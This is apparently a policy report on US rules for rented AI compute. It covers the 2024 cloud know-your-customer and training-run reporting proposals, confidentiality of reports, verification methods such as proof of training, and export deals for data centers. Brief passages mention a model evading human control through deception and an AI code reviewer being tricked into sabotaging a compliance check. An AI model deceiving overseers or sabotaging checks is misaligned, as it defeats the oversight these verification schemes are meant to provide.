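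The proposal carried out parts of two executive orders. President Trump issued Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. It called for identity checks and restrictions on accounts. Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, added the reports on training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The provisions from both orders applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means rented computing power, storage and networking on which customers run their own software.

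### One customer's path through the rule

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to rent chips from an American cloud company for a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Before opening an account, the cloud company has to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is a person who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. An American startup would also face checks if an investor in Toronto owned 30 percent of it.

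For the Malaysian company, the provider must collect names, addresses, the country of incorporation, the source of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to access the account. It must then confirm the identities well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. The Bureau left the method to each provider and did not ask for national identity numbers because it thought that would be too burdensome. Each provider also needs a written plan for refusing, limiting or closing accounts when it can't confirm an identity, and must keep its records for two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it.

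At this stage the rule distinguishes only between Americans and everyone else, so a Japanese or Chinese company would face the same checks as the Malaysian one.

The Malaysian company might instead rent through a reseller in Singapore. The American provider would have to ensure that the reseller's identity checks met the same standard, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not corrected a failure. The Bureau decided not to count the foreign subsidiaries of American companies as American providers. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services would presumably have been a foreign reseller, but the rule might not have covered one that owned its data center.

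A provider must report a training run once it knows that a transaction results, or could result, in the training of a covered model. Knowledge has the same broad meaning as in export law. In the proposal's example, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. The duty can also arise partway through a project, if changes to the training procedure turn a smaller model into a covered one.

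The provider must report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller has the same period to report to the provider, which must pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The report identifies the Malaysian company and its owners, and gives the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the main type of AI chip. It also describes how the developer protects its model weights, and lists any incident in the previous four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code. If the Bureau asks for more information, the provider has another 15 days to answer.

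A cloud company can count chips and hours, but it would have to ask the Malaysian company about past thefts. The first report does not cover what the model can do or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities, although the Bureau could ask about national security risks in follow-up questions.

The Malaysian company needs no permission, so it can train while the Bureau reads the report. If its contract describes the planned run, the government would probably learn of it in time. But if the provider recognizes the run only after it has started, the report may come too late. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster with the computing power of about 400,000 H100s would finish the run within the 15 days.

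### Which models the rule covered

The rule covered large AI models with capabilities that someone could use in malicious cyber activity, such as finding software flaws, choosing targets or spreading disinformation. Such a model also had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". Order 14110 defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks include helping a non-expert design a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against misuse can still meet the definition.

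A cloud company would struggle to apply this test to a model that its customer hadn't trained yet. The proposal therefore added that a model counts if it meets technical conditions that the Commerce Department would publish later and update as technology changed. The Bureau said these might include an amount of compute used in pre-training. It gave no figure, though the 10^26 operations in Order 14110 were the obvious candidate.

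This approach would have let officials adjust the threshold quickly, but it asked companies to comment on a duty without knowing whom it covered. Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that, without narrow technical limits, the definition could include any sufficiently large model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud companies, web hosts and domain registrars, also objected to the Bureau's plan to publish the conditions as "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without asking for comments because such rules only explain existing duties. The coalition argued that setting a threshold for who must report creates a new duty. The Bureau called the conditions "binding", which supports the coalition's argument.

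### Restricting a customer or a country

The country-based part of the proposal consisted of two "special measures" from the 2021 order. The first let the Secretary of Commerce forbid or set conditions on accounts for people in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people offer or obtain American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The second let the Secretary do the same for particular foreign persons with a pattern of such conduct.

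Before restricting accounts from Malaysia, for example, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and the intelligence community. The Secretary would consider how much malicious activity came from Malaysia, whether hackers had obtained American services there and whether it had a treaty with the US on legal assistance. The Secretary would also consider the likely harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The proposal was inconsistent about when a measure would bind providers: the preamble has it taking effect 30 days after publication, but the text of the rule gives them at least 180 days.

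Export tiers restrict a Chinese company because of where its headquarters are, whereas a special measure would have required evidence of cyber abuse. If the Malaysian company had trained a very large model without engaging in cyber abuse, the report on its training run would not have given the Secretary grounds for a special measure.

The Bureau had a less direct way to act on such a report. When it assessed a provider, it could consider whether foreign customers were likely to train covered models on the provider's chips and recommend measures to address that risk. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the Bureau could count this against it in later assessments. The Bureau could also review the provider's transactions under separate powers over technology supply chains.

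Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran an approved program to prevent abuse of their services. Exempt providers would still have had to report training runs. The civil penalty for a violation was up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher.

### The September 2024 proposal for American developers

The January proposal left out American developers. A second proposal, which the Bureau published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would cover them. An American company would have to notify the Bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Any American individual or company that acquired or owned a very large cluster would also have to notify the Bureau.

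The Bureau kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second but proposed raising the minimum networking speed from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. It also specified that chip speeds should exclude sparsity, which doubles the H100's advertised speed.

Companies would file every quarter. A notice due on April 15, for example, would list the activities planned until October 15. The Bureau would then send the company questions about its training activities, who owned and held the model weights, its security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behavior. The company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported an activity would have to keep filing for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

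The Bureau expected the duty to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The Bureau already had some experience, having sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, three days before it published the cloud proposal.

| | January 2024 proposal | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | American cloud company | American developer or cluster owner |
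| Whose activity | A foreign customer's | Its own |
| Trigger | Technical conditions to be published later | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 10^20 operations per second |
| Timing | Within 15 days | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |
| Results of safety tests | Not in the first report | In answers to the Bureau's questions |
| Statute | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Defense Production Act |

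### How close the proposals came to a universal duty

Together, the proposals would have covered both an American developer that trained a model in Texas and a Malaysian company that rented American chips for the same purpose. This took two rules partly because of limits in the statutes behind them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so it is a poor basis for regulating an American company that uses its own chips. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information on whether American industry can support national defense, which gives it no obvious power over a company in Malaysia.

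Even so, many training runs would have fallen outside both rules. A French company that trained a model on its own Nvidia chips in France would not have had to report. Neither would a Chinese company that rented from a Singaporean operator, as long as the operator owned the chips and was not reselling an American service. The September proposal included the foreign branches of American companies but not companies organized under foreign law, so an American developer's Malaysian subsidiary could have trained a model in its own data center without reporting. The reporting duty was close to universal only for training runs that American companies conducted or hosted.

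American developers would have had to describe their safety tests, while reports on foreign developers would mainly have covered identity, scale and security. This difference makes little sense as a way to reduce risk, because a foreign model is no less likely to be dangerous and the government would know less about it to begin with. The main purpose of the January proposal may instead have been to find out which foreigners were using American computing power, and for what.

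### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Researchers had already suggested that cloud companies could help oversee AI development. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed adapting banks' identity checks for cloud customers. They argued that governments can control rented chips more precisely than exported ones, because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses and suspend access at any time. They wanted the scheme to apply above a compute threshold that officials would keep adjusting, so that it would affect few customers outside frontier AI. Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposed four roles for cloud companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules.

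Neither proposal cites this research. The identity checks come from the 2021 order, and *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared only after the January proposal, so its direct influence may have been small. But the January proposal resembles Egan and Heim's scheme in requiring cloud companies to keep records and report large training runs above an adjustable threshold. The main difference is that the proposal also required identity checks on every foreign customer, however little computing they rented. Most objections were about these checks.

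### Objections to the cloud proposal

In 2021, the Bureau had asked for comments on the identity checks and received 21. Many commenters supported broad record-keeping, while others said that hackers would evade the checks or that customers would move to foreign providers. In response, the Bureau let providers design their own procedures and offered the exemption to those with anti-abuse programs.

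**Scope and privacy.** The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was dissatisfied with the proposal's scope. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", but it did not define that phrase, and the coalition feared that it could include blog hosting. The Bureau had said that the definition included proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic. If that meant virtual private networks, people under repressive governments might have to give their names and addresses to use a service that protects their privacy.

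A provider also can't know which customers are foreign without checking everyone. The Bureau answered that providers would collect basic information from all customers but verify only the foreign ones. This does not fully meet the objection, because the rule also required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American.

The Bureau estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be very useful. It assumed 25 affected providers for the low estimate and 1,837 for the high one, while the coalition pointed to a Census category with over 17,000 businesses. The Bureau expected an identity check to take 20 minutes. The coalition compared this with a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Banks probably investigate their clients more thoroughly than this rule required, so the comparison may be unfair. One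 coalition member gave a more relevant estimate, that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks.

**Effectiveness.** The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee concluded in 2023 that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers, who can use stolen identities or switch to providers outside the US. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that little public information about the threat was available nearly a decade after the government declared a national emergency over it. The Bureau admitted that it lacked the data to estimate the value of the rule's benefits, though it considered the costs of cyberattacks "undoubtedly high".

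These are good arguments against checking everyone who rents a small server, since a hacker may need only a cheap one for a few days. They are much weaker against requiring reports on training runs, because nobody can rent enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations with a stolen credit card.

The coalition also argued that providers can't see what their customers are running and would have to rely on what customers tell them. That is partly true, since a provider may be unable to distinguish training from other work. But it knows how many chips each customer rents, and it could question the few who rent enough for a covered run. The coalition wanted the rule to let providers rely on what customers certified about their models. That would be reasonable for most customers, but a dishonest one could easily avoid a report by certifying something false.

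The Bureau could have avoided most of the problems with cost and privacy by limiting the identity checks to customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as Egan and Heim suggested. The risk of losing customers would have remained, because a foreign developer that wants to keep its plans from the US government has a reason to rent elsewhere. If it does, the US loses the business and the information.

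### Where the proposals stand and what Congress has done

Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule by late 2026, although it is unclear whether the Bureau has formally withdrawn them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which was the basis for the September 2024 proposal and for the training-run reports in the January 2024 proposal. This left the training-compute layer without an executive order behind it. The country layer, made up of the identity checks on direct customers and the special measures, kept its basis in Trump's own 2021 order.

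Congress has been working on a different approach. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill on December 17, 2025, according to McCormick's office (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its own version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would add remote access to what the Bureau can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau could then require a license for the rental itself, even if no chips are shipped, and penalize violations. Latham & Watkins say the bill covers controlled items in the United States, so it could apply to a Chinese company that rents chips located in Texas.

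After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still moving through Congress on July 30, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Bureau's November rule still regulates remote access through chip shipments, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, supports the legislation but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. Such laws have to cover every service that rents out advanced chips without also regulating ordinary web hosting, which the 2024 proposal might have done.

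The bill would let the Bureau control access to chips, which would mainly strengthen the country layer. It would not by itself bring back the reports on training runs, though the Bureau could perhaps ask for similar information when a cloud company applied for a license.

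## Training-run reports as safety records and as intelligence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, would also have received training-run reports under both 2024 proposals. A foreign developer's cloud provider would therefore have had to describe the developer's largest training run to the agency that controls the developer's supply of hardware.

### One report with two readers

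Suppose the Malaysian company sends a safety regulator a report on its planned run, and an intelligence agency gets a copy.

| Field and entry | What the safety regulator learns | What the intelligence agency learns |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: a company in Johor, and its owners | Whom to question or fine | Whether a Chinese company is behind it |
| Location: a street address in Johor | Whose laws apply and where to inspect | Where to watch, eavesdrop or attack |
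| Compute: 2 × 10^26 operations | Which thresholds the run exceeds | How close the company is to the frontier |
| Dates: March 1 to April 28, 2027 | When to ask for tests | When there will be finished weights to steal |
| Purpose: a general-purpose model that writes software | Which tests matter most | Whether an army might want it |
| Security: 40 employees can copy the weights; someone stole source code in 2025 | How easily a thief could take the model | How to take it |
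| Test results: an earlier version found serious flaws in common software | What to fix before release | What the model could do in a cyberattack |

The fields reveal more together than separately. From the compute and the dates, an analyst can estimate that the company needs about 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, even if it never mentions its hardware. If exporters have reported sending it only 60,000, the analyst has reason to look for smuggling. The street address is less of a secret than it seems, because satellites can probably find a site of that size.

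Some details are of much use only to the intelligence agency. The January 2024 proposal called for credit card or account numbers, cryptocurrency wallets, and the date, time and IP address of each login. These could show that the money or the engineers were in China, but would not help anyone make the model safer. The proposal had no field for the run's purpose, which a safety regulator would want to know.

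Security measures are the most awkward field in a training-run report. A regulator needs to know whether a thief could copy the weights, but a detailed answer would help the thief. An independent assessor could visit the company and certify that it met a standard, so the company wouldn't have to send the details to the regulator. Test results are harder to shorten, because a regulator can't judge a dangerous ability from a certificate showing only that someone tested for it.

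In a September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to collect American developers' test results for both safety and national defense. The tests covered biological weapons, software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The Bureau would use such information to judge whether defense contractors could rely on a model, whether the government should stimulate the development of particular kinds of model, and how to prepare for adversaries that use them. Its announcement listed reliability, resistance to cyberattacks, and misuse by foreign adversaries together as reasons to collect the data. Combining these purposes is reasonable for a government dealing with its own companies, but a foreign company would have more reason to worry about how its results would be used.

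### Why a developer might hold back

Safety oversight works best when a developer reports early and includes what went wrong. A safety regulator could use the Malaysian company's report of its stolen source code, for example, to demand better security and to warn other developers. An export official could use the same report as a reason to refuse the company's next chip order, since whatever the company trains might end up in China. The company's lawyers would know this and would probably advise it to describe the theft as narrowly as the law allowed.

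It could also rent its chips from a provider based outside the US. This is less feasible for a company that needs huge numbers of the best chips, since most of those are American even when located abroad. But such a company could still omit information from its reports.

A safety regulator shouldn't avoid intelligence agencies altogether, because they may be the only ones who can catch a false report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists intelligence gathering among 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means, such as satellites. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their series on hardware guarantees for AI chips, expect national intelligence agencies to look for cheating and report their findings to an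 international body. In both cases, intelligence helps check compliance without requiring inspectors to hand over what developers told them.

### Legal limits on reuse

The existing laws and the US proposals differ in what officials may do with the information once they have it.

| Rule | Recipient | Main limit | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 proposal | Commerce Department, through the cloud company | Providers restrict access to customers' identity records | Providers may share threat information with the government |
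| September 2024 proposal | Bureau of Industry and Security | No publication or disclosure of confidential answers | The president finds that secrecy harms national defense |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | European Commission | Officials request only what is strictly necessary, protect trade secrets and delete data they no longer need | Exchange with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
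| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public records requests | Officials may send incident reports to the federal government |

The September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act. According to the text on GovInfo, an official who willfully discloses protected information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. This should deter leaks to competitors, but it may not stop the Bureau from giving a report to an intelligence agency. An older clause, quoted in the statute's notes, kept certain data on price controls from "another Federal agency", with a few exceptions, but Congress removed it and the current text has no such wording. The Bureau also conducts its industry surveys at the request of other departments, including Defense, so they would expect to see at least some of the results. The president could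 also lift the protection in the interest of national defense, which is the reason an intelligence agency would give for wanting the data.

The January proposal was even less reassuring for foreign customers. It would have become part of the Commerce Department's rules on technology supply chains. Those rules let the department share confidential filings with other US agencies and with allied or partner governments, as far as national security requires, according to the copy of the federal code on CustomsMobile. It is unclear whether this provision would have covered training-run reports. The Bureau did want providers to keep identity records so that investigators could obtain them. A provider that volunteered forensic information to investigators would also have had a better chance of an exemption from the identity checks.

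The EU has the strictest limits of the four. Its law doesn't mention intelligence agencies, but the duty to request only necessary information and then delete it comes close to a ban on reuse, because officials can't search deleted records for a new purpose. Member states, rather than the Commission, issue export licenses for chips, so developers have less reason to fear that reporting candidly will limit their access to hardware.

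California avoids part of the problem by collecting less. Developers do not have to announce a training run in advance. The largest ones send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Before officials pass on an incident report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. But once the federal government has the report, California has little control over who reads it.

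### Reactions outside the US

The cloud proposal has apparently never taken effect, so the evidence on how foreigners would respond comes mostly from similar demands. The Bureau received comments in 2021, before training-run reports were part of the plan. Several commenters asked how the identity checks would fit with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and some worried that the checks would disrupt negotiations over data flows between the US and other countries. Others instead wanted the rule to restore American investigators' access to ownership records for internet domains, which had become harder to get since the GDPR. The Bureau answered that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions.

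European and Chinese law both limit foreign officials' access to data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law goes further by forbidding organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without the government's approval. A Chinese developer might therefore break Chinese law by filing a complete report abroad.

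Cloud companies can't promise to keep their customers' data from the US government. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, although he said this had not happened. He was speaking about public-sector data, but a developer deciding where to train a secret model would have the same concern. Ansari also cites research that found resistance to compute governance in countries that fear American dominance and "AI protectionism".

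### Inspectors in Iraq and the nuclear agency's rules

Governments have faced this conflict before. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without the commission's knowledge and used it to listen to the Iraqi military.

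The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before the US and Britain bombed Iraq, and they did not return for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed them from the beginning, so spying can't explain the whole failure, but it did make Iraq's complaints credible to governments that might otherwise have dismissed them. The UN directly employed the staff of the commission's successor, whose head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors.

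The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked under written confidentiality rules for decades. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets learned on the job. Under its standard safeguards agreement of 1972, the agency may not give what it learns to any other state, except for certain information that goes to its governing board. It may publish summary information about nuclear material if the countries concerned agree. A country can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, so that no copy leaves. AI regulators could use the same arrangement for a developer's security plans.

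Good rules do not guarantee trust. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the US bombed its nuclear sites, and its foreign minister accused the agency's head of helping to bring about the attacks.

The comparison with AI fails in three ways. The Security Council imposed inspections on a defeated country that could not move its factories abroad, whereas a developer may be able to train its models in another country. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium without learning how to build a better centrifuge, but someone repeating a developer's safety tests may need access to the model, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. Most importantly, the IAEA belongs to its member states collectively, while the 2024 proposals would have sent reports straight to one government. That arrangement is closer to the intelligence operation Iraq said UNSCOM had become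 than to the inspection body the UN intended.

### Designs that reveal less

The simplest remedy is to send the report to an independent recipient. Within a country, this could be a safety agency that has no part in export licensing and may pass on information only about specified emergencies. Between countries, it would have to be a joint body like the IAEA. Neither needs new technology, but in 2026 no international body receives training-run reports, and rival governments would first have to agree on who staffs it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that inspections between the US and China could ever be "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the other not to use them for spying. An independent recipient reduces that problem, but its employees could still spy for their home countries.

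Regulators could also publish aggregate reports using existing methods. From January 2027, California must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about safety incidents. Aggregation works less well for training runs because so few companies conduct them. If a regulator published the total compute of four developers, each could subtract its own share to find the combined total of the other three.

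Cloud companies can already count a customer's chip-hours without looking at its code or data, and that count may be enough to show that the customer stayed below a limit. Ansari describes getting stronger evidence from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip whose contents even the chip's owner can't read. The chip would sign a statement that a run used less than a certain amount of compute, or that a safety test gave a particular result. The regulator could check the signature without seeing the model's design, training data or weights.

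Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training runs use thousands. An attacker may also be able to infer protected data from the chip's power use. Ansari therefore lists this method among those that still need research and development.

A "proof of training" would check the developer's account of the whole run:

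1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used in between.
2. It sends the regulator a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the record but would change if anyone altered it.
3. After the run, inspectors pick a few segments and repeat the training from one saved copy to the next.
4. If the results match, the developer's account of those segments is probably true.

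Repeating a segment of a training run requires the weights and data. Mathematical proofs could avoid this, but they take far too much computing at this scale. Shavit, whom Ansari cites, suggests doing the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. No such system was ready for use in 2026. Even with one, an honest record of one run would not rule out that the developer had other chips or conducted other runs.

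Scher suggests that an AI system could also read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell the human inspectors only whether it had found a violation. Companies already use AI to review code for bugs, so parts of this exist. But outsiders would have to confirm that the review took place every time, that nobody had tricked the reviewing model, and that the model was not sabotaging the check.

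Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include cryptographic proof of training. Physical inspection can be used now, but an inspector in a data center sees much more than whether a training run stayed within a limit.

Hardware that reports on itself raises the suspicion that it also reports to someone else. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. To address such fears, Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither bloc could exploit a secret weakness in its own part. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price. The device would still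 need a tamper-proof enclosure that both sides trusted, and nobody had built one for this purpose by 2026.

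## Trusted data centers and negotiated access to chips

The US government has already asked some foreign data centers to admit inspectors and file regular reports, and offered them easier access to chips in return. Under country tiers alone, a buyer has little chance of improving its access, because it can't easily move its headquarters. Conditional access lets a buyer outside the favored countries get chips by accepting obligations. In 2024 the government wrote standard conditions under which any suitable operator could apply. Since 2025 it has mostly negotiated with individual governments, and the terms have come to include investment in the United States.

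### The data center program of October 2024

A validated end user is a buyer that the US government approves in advance, so exporters can ship controlled items to it without a license for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security created this status in 2007 and offered it only in China and India, where companies such as the chip designer AMD received it. On October 2, 2024, the Bureau extended it to data centers through a final rule in the Federal Register.

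The new program was open to data centers in countries where exporters needed a license to send advanced chips, except the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. Data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were eligible at the time. A Malaysian operator had no use for the program in 2024 because it could buy chips without a license. The Bureau expected ten applications.

Suppose an operator in Abu Dhabi applied. It would have to give the Bureau a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented this, and describe any dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists. It would also explain:

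- how it guards each site and controls which employees can enter or log in
- how it meets US government cybersecurity standards, monitors its systems and responds to incidents
- how its network works and who supplies its equipment
- how much computing power each intended use requires

That last item belongs to a "technology control plan". It is the only part of the application that comes close to a report on training runs, but the rule doesn't require applicants to say what models anyone will train.

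A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides on applications, the Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the program. The committee considers the operator's record of obeying export controls, its ties to foreign companies and its willingness to accept on-site reviews. It also considers the host country's own export controls and whether its government has given assurances that the technology will be safe and secure. The operator in Abu Dhabi would therefore have needed the Emirati government to negotiate with Washington on its behalf.

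If the committee agrees, the Bureau sends an approval letter with conditions that depend on the risks of the case. The operator might have to refuse access to anyone working for a country of concern, or limit how much computing power it rents to such customers. So the Bureau was considering a limit on remote access two years before it set one at 12,000,000 TPP for all data centers abroad. The operator may use the chips only at approved sites. It can't pass them to another company in the same country or use them for the weapons programs and other activities that US export law prohibits.

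Every six months, the operator of a trusted data center reports which chips it has, when they arrived, who its customers are and how they use the computing power. US officials can inspect its records on site. In return, exporters can send the operator nearly everything a data center needs without waiting for individual licenses. An unsuccessful applicant can still apply for ordinary licenses.

### Withdrawal, and who took part

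The Bureau can change, suspend or revoke the status at any time. It has used this power against chip factories, though apparently not against data centers. According to a September 2 notice in the Federal Register (2025), the committee removed the Chinese operations of Samsung and SK hynix, and a former Intel factory in Dalian, from the older program. The Bureau presented the decision as closing a loophole for foreign chipmakers and did not accuse them of breaking their conditions. The removals show that the government is willing to withdraw the status, but they also give buyers less reason to spend heavily on compliance, since they may lose the status even if they comply.

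No company appears to have obtained the data center status. The most likely explanation is that the government kept changing its policy. The Bureau revised the program in January 2025, three and a half months after creating it, and announced in May that it would not enforce the rule containing the revision. An operator preparing an application that year would have had trouble telling which version applied.

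The program may no longer exist. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that the November 2026 rule removed the data center framework from the regulations. Gayed also describes the change as the end of the program's "caps", which only the January 2025 version had. The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the program, but the amendment could have either abolished the program or restored its original terms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) names two parts of the Diffusion Rule that survived, and neither is the revised data center program. The 2025 version therefore seems to be gone, but it is less clear whether the original was also abolished.

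This now matters to the Malaysian company, which has needed a license for advanced chips since November 19. If the original program remains in place, the company could seek a single approval for its data center. Otherwise, it has to apply for licenses as it orders chips.

### The universal and national versions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, split the data center program in two. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, companies based in the US or one of 18 listed allies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Companies based elsewhere, except in Macau and the D:5 countries, could apply for national status.

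The limits on universal status were shares of a company's total AI computing power. It had to keep at least 75 percent in the US and the allied countries combined, and it could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the US. If an American cloud company had owned the equivalent of one million H100s, for example:

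| Location | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 |
| United States and allies together | At least 750,000 |
| All other permitted countries together | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those countries, such as Malaysia | At most 70,000 |

That company alone could have installed more chips in Malaysia than the country's default allocation of about 50,000, which didn't apply to validated operators. It could also have sent more chips abroad as it bought more at home, much as the January 2026 rule lets exports to China rise with American purchases.

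National status instead capped each company's chips at a number that rose every quarter, reaching about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A single Emirati company could have received more than six times its country's default allocation. Using all of these chips at 40 percent utilization, it could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about nine days. To control such a company, the Bureau relied on conditions, including the Diffusion Rule's restrictions on storing and training large closed models, rather than on keeping chips scarce.

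### Bargains with the Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to deal with governments directly. In May 2025, during the president's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced a partnership that included a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. According to press reports, the plan would send the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company, and most of the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centers in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

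The licenses came more slowly and for smaller quantities. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. That same week, the US and Saudi Arabia signed their own AI partnership, and the Saudi crown prince raised a pledge to invest in the US from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The pledge covered far more than AI and was not formally a condition of the chip sales.

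A GB300 chip does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 of them equal nearly 90,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Both companies would therefore have enough hardware to exceed the main American training-compute thresholds, though they may use it mostly to run finished models for customers.

On July 10, 2026, the US went further by letting the Emirati government and approved companies get advanced computing items without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American firms operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. The UAE was the first Arab country to join group A:5, the export regulations' list of trusted partners, according to *Major US boost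 for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

The Commerce Department justified this by citing decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" during the US and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It added that the UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had over $1 trillion invested in the US. These are reasons to reward an ally, but they have little bearing on whether chips in Abu Dhabi are safe from smugglers, and none on what anyone will train on them.

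The approved list serves much the same purpose as validated status, since exporters can ship freely to the companies on it. Under the 2024 program, though, an operator could read the criteria in advance and prepare an application. Companies in other countries can hardly copy the UAE's route, which depended on a war and a trillion dollars. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status in July, so Humain presumably still needs licenses. Under the November rule on remote access, even G42 would probably need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

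### The draft of March 2026

A possible replacement for the Diffusion Rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", went to other agencies for review on February 26, 2026. It would have restricted AI chip exports to anywhere in the world without US approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

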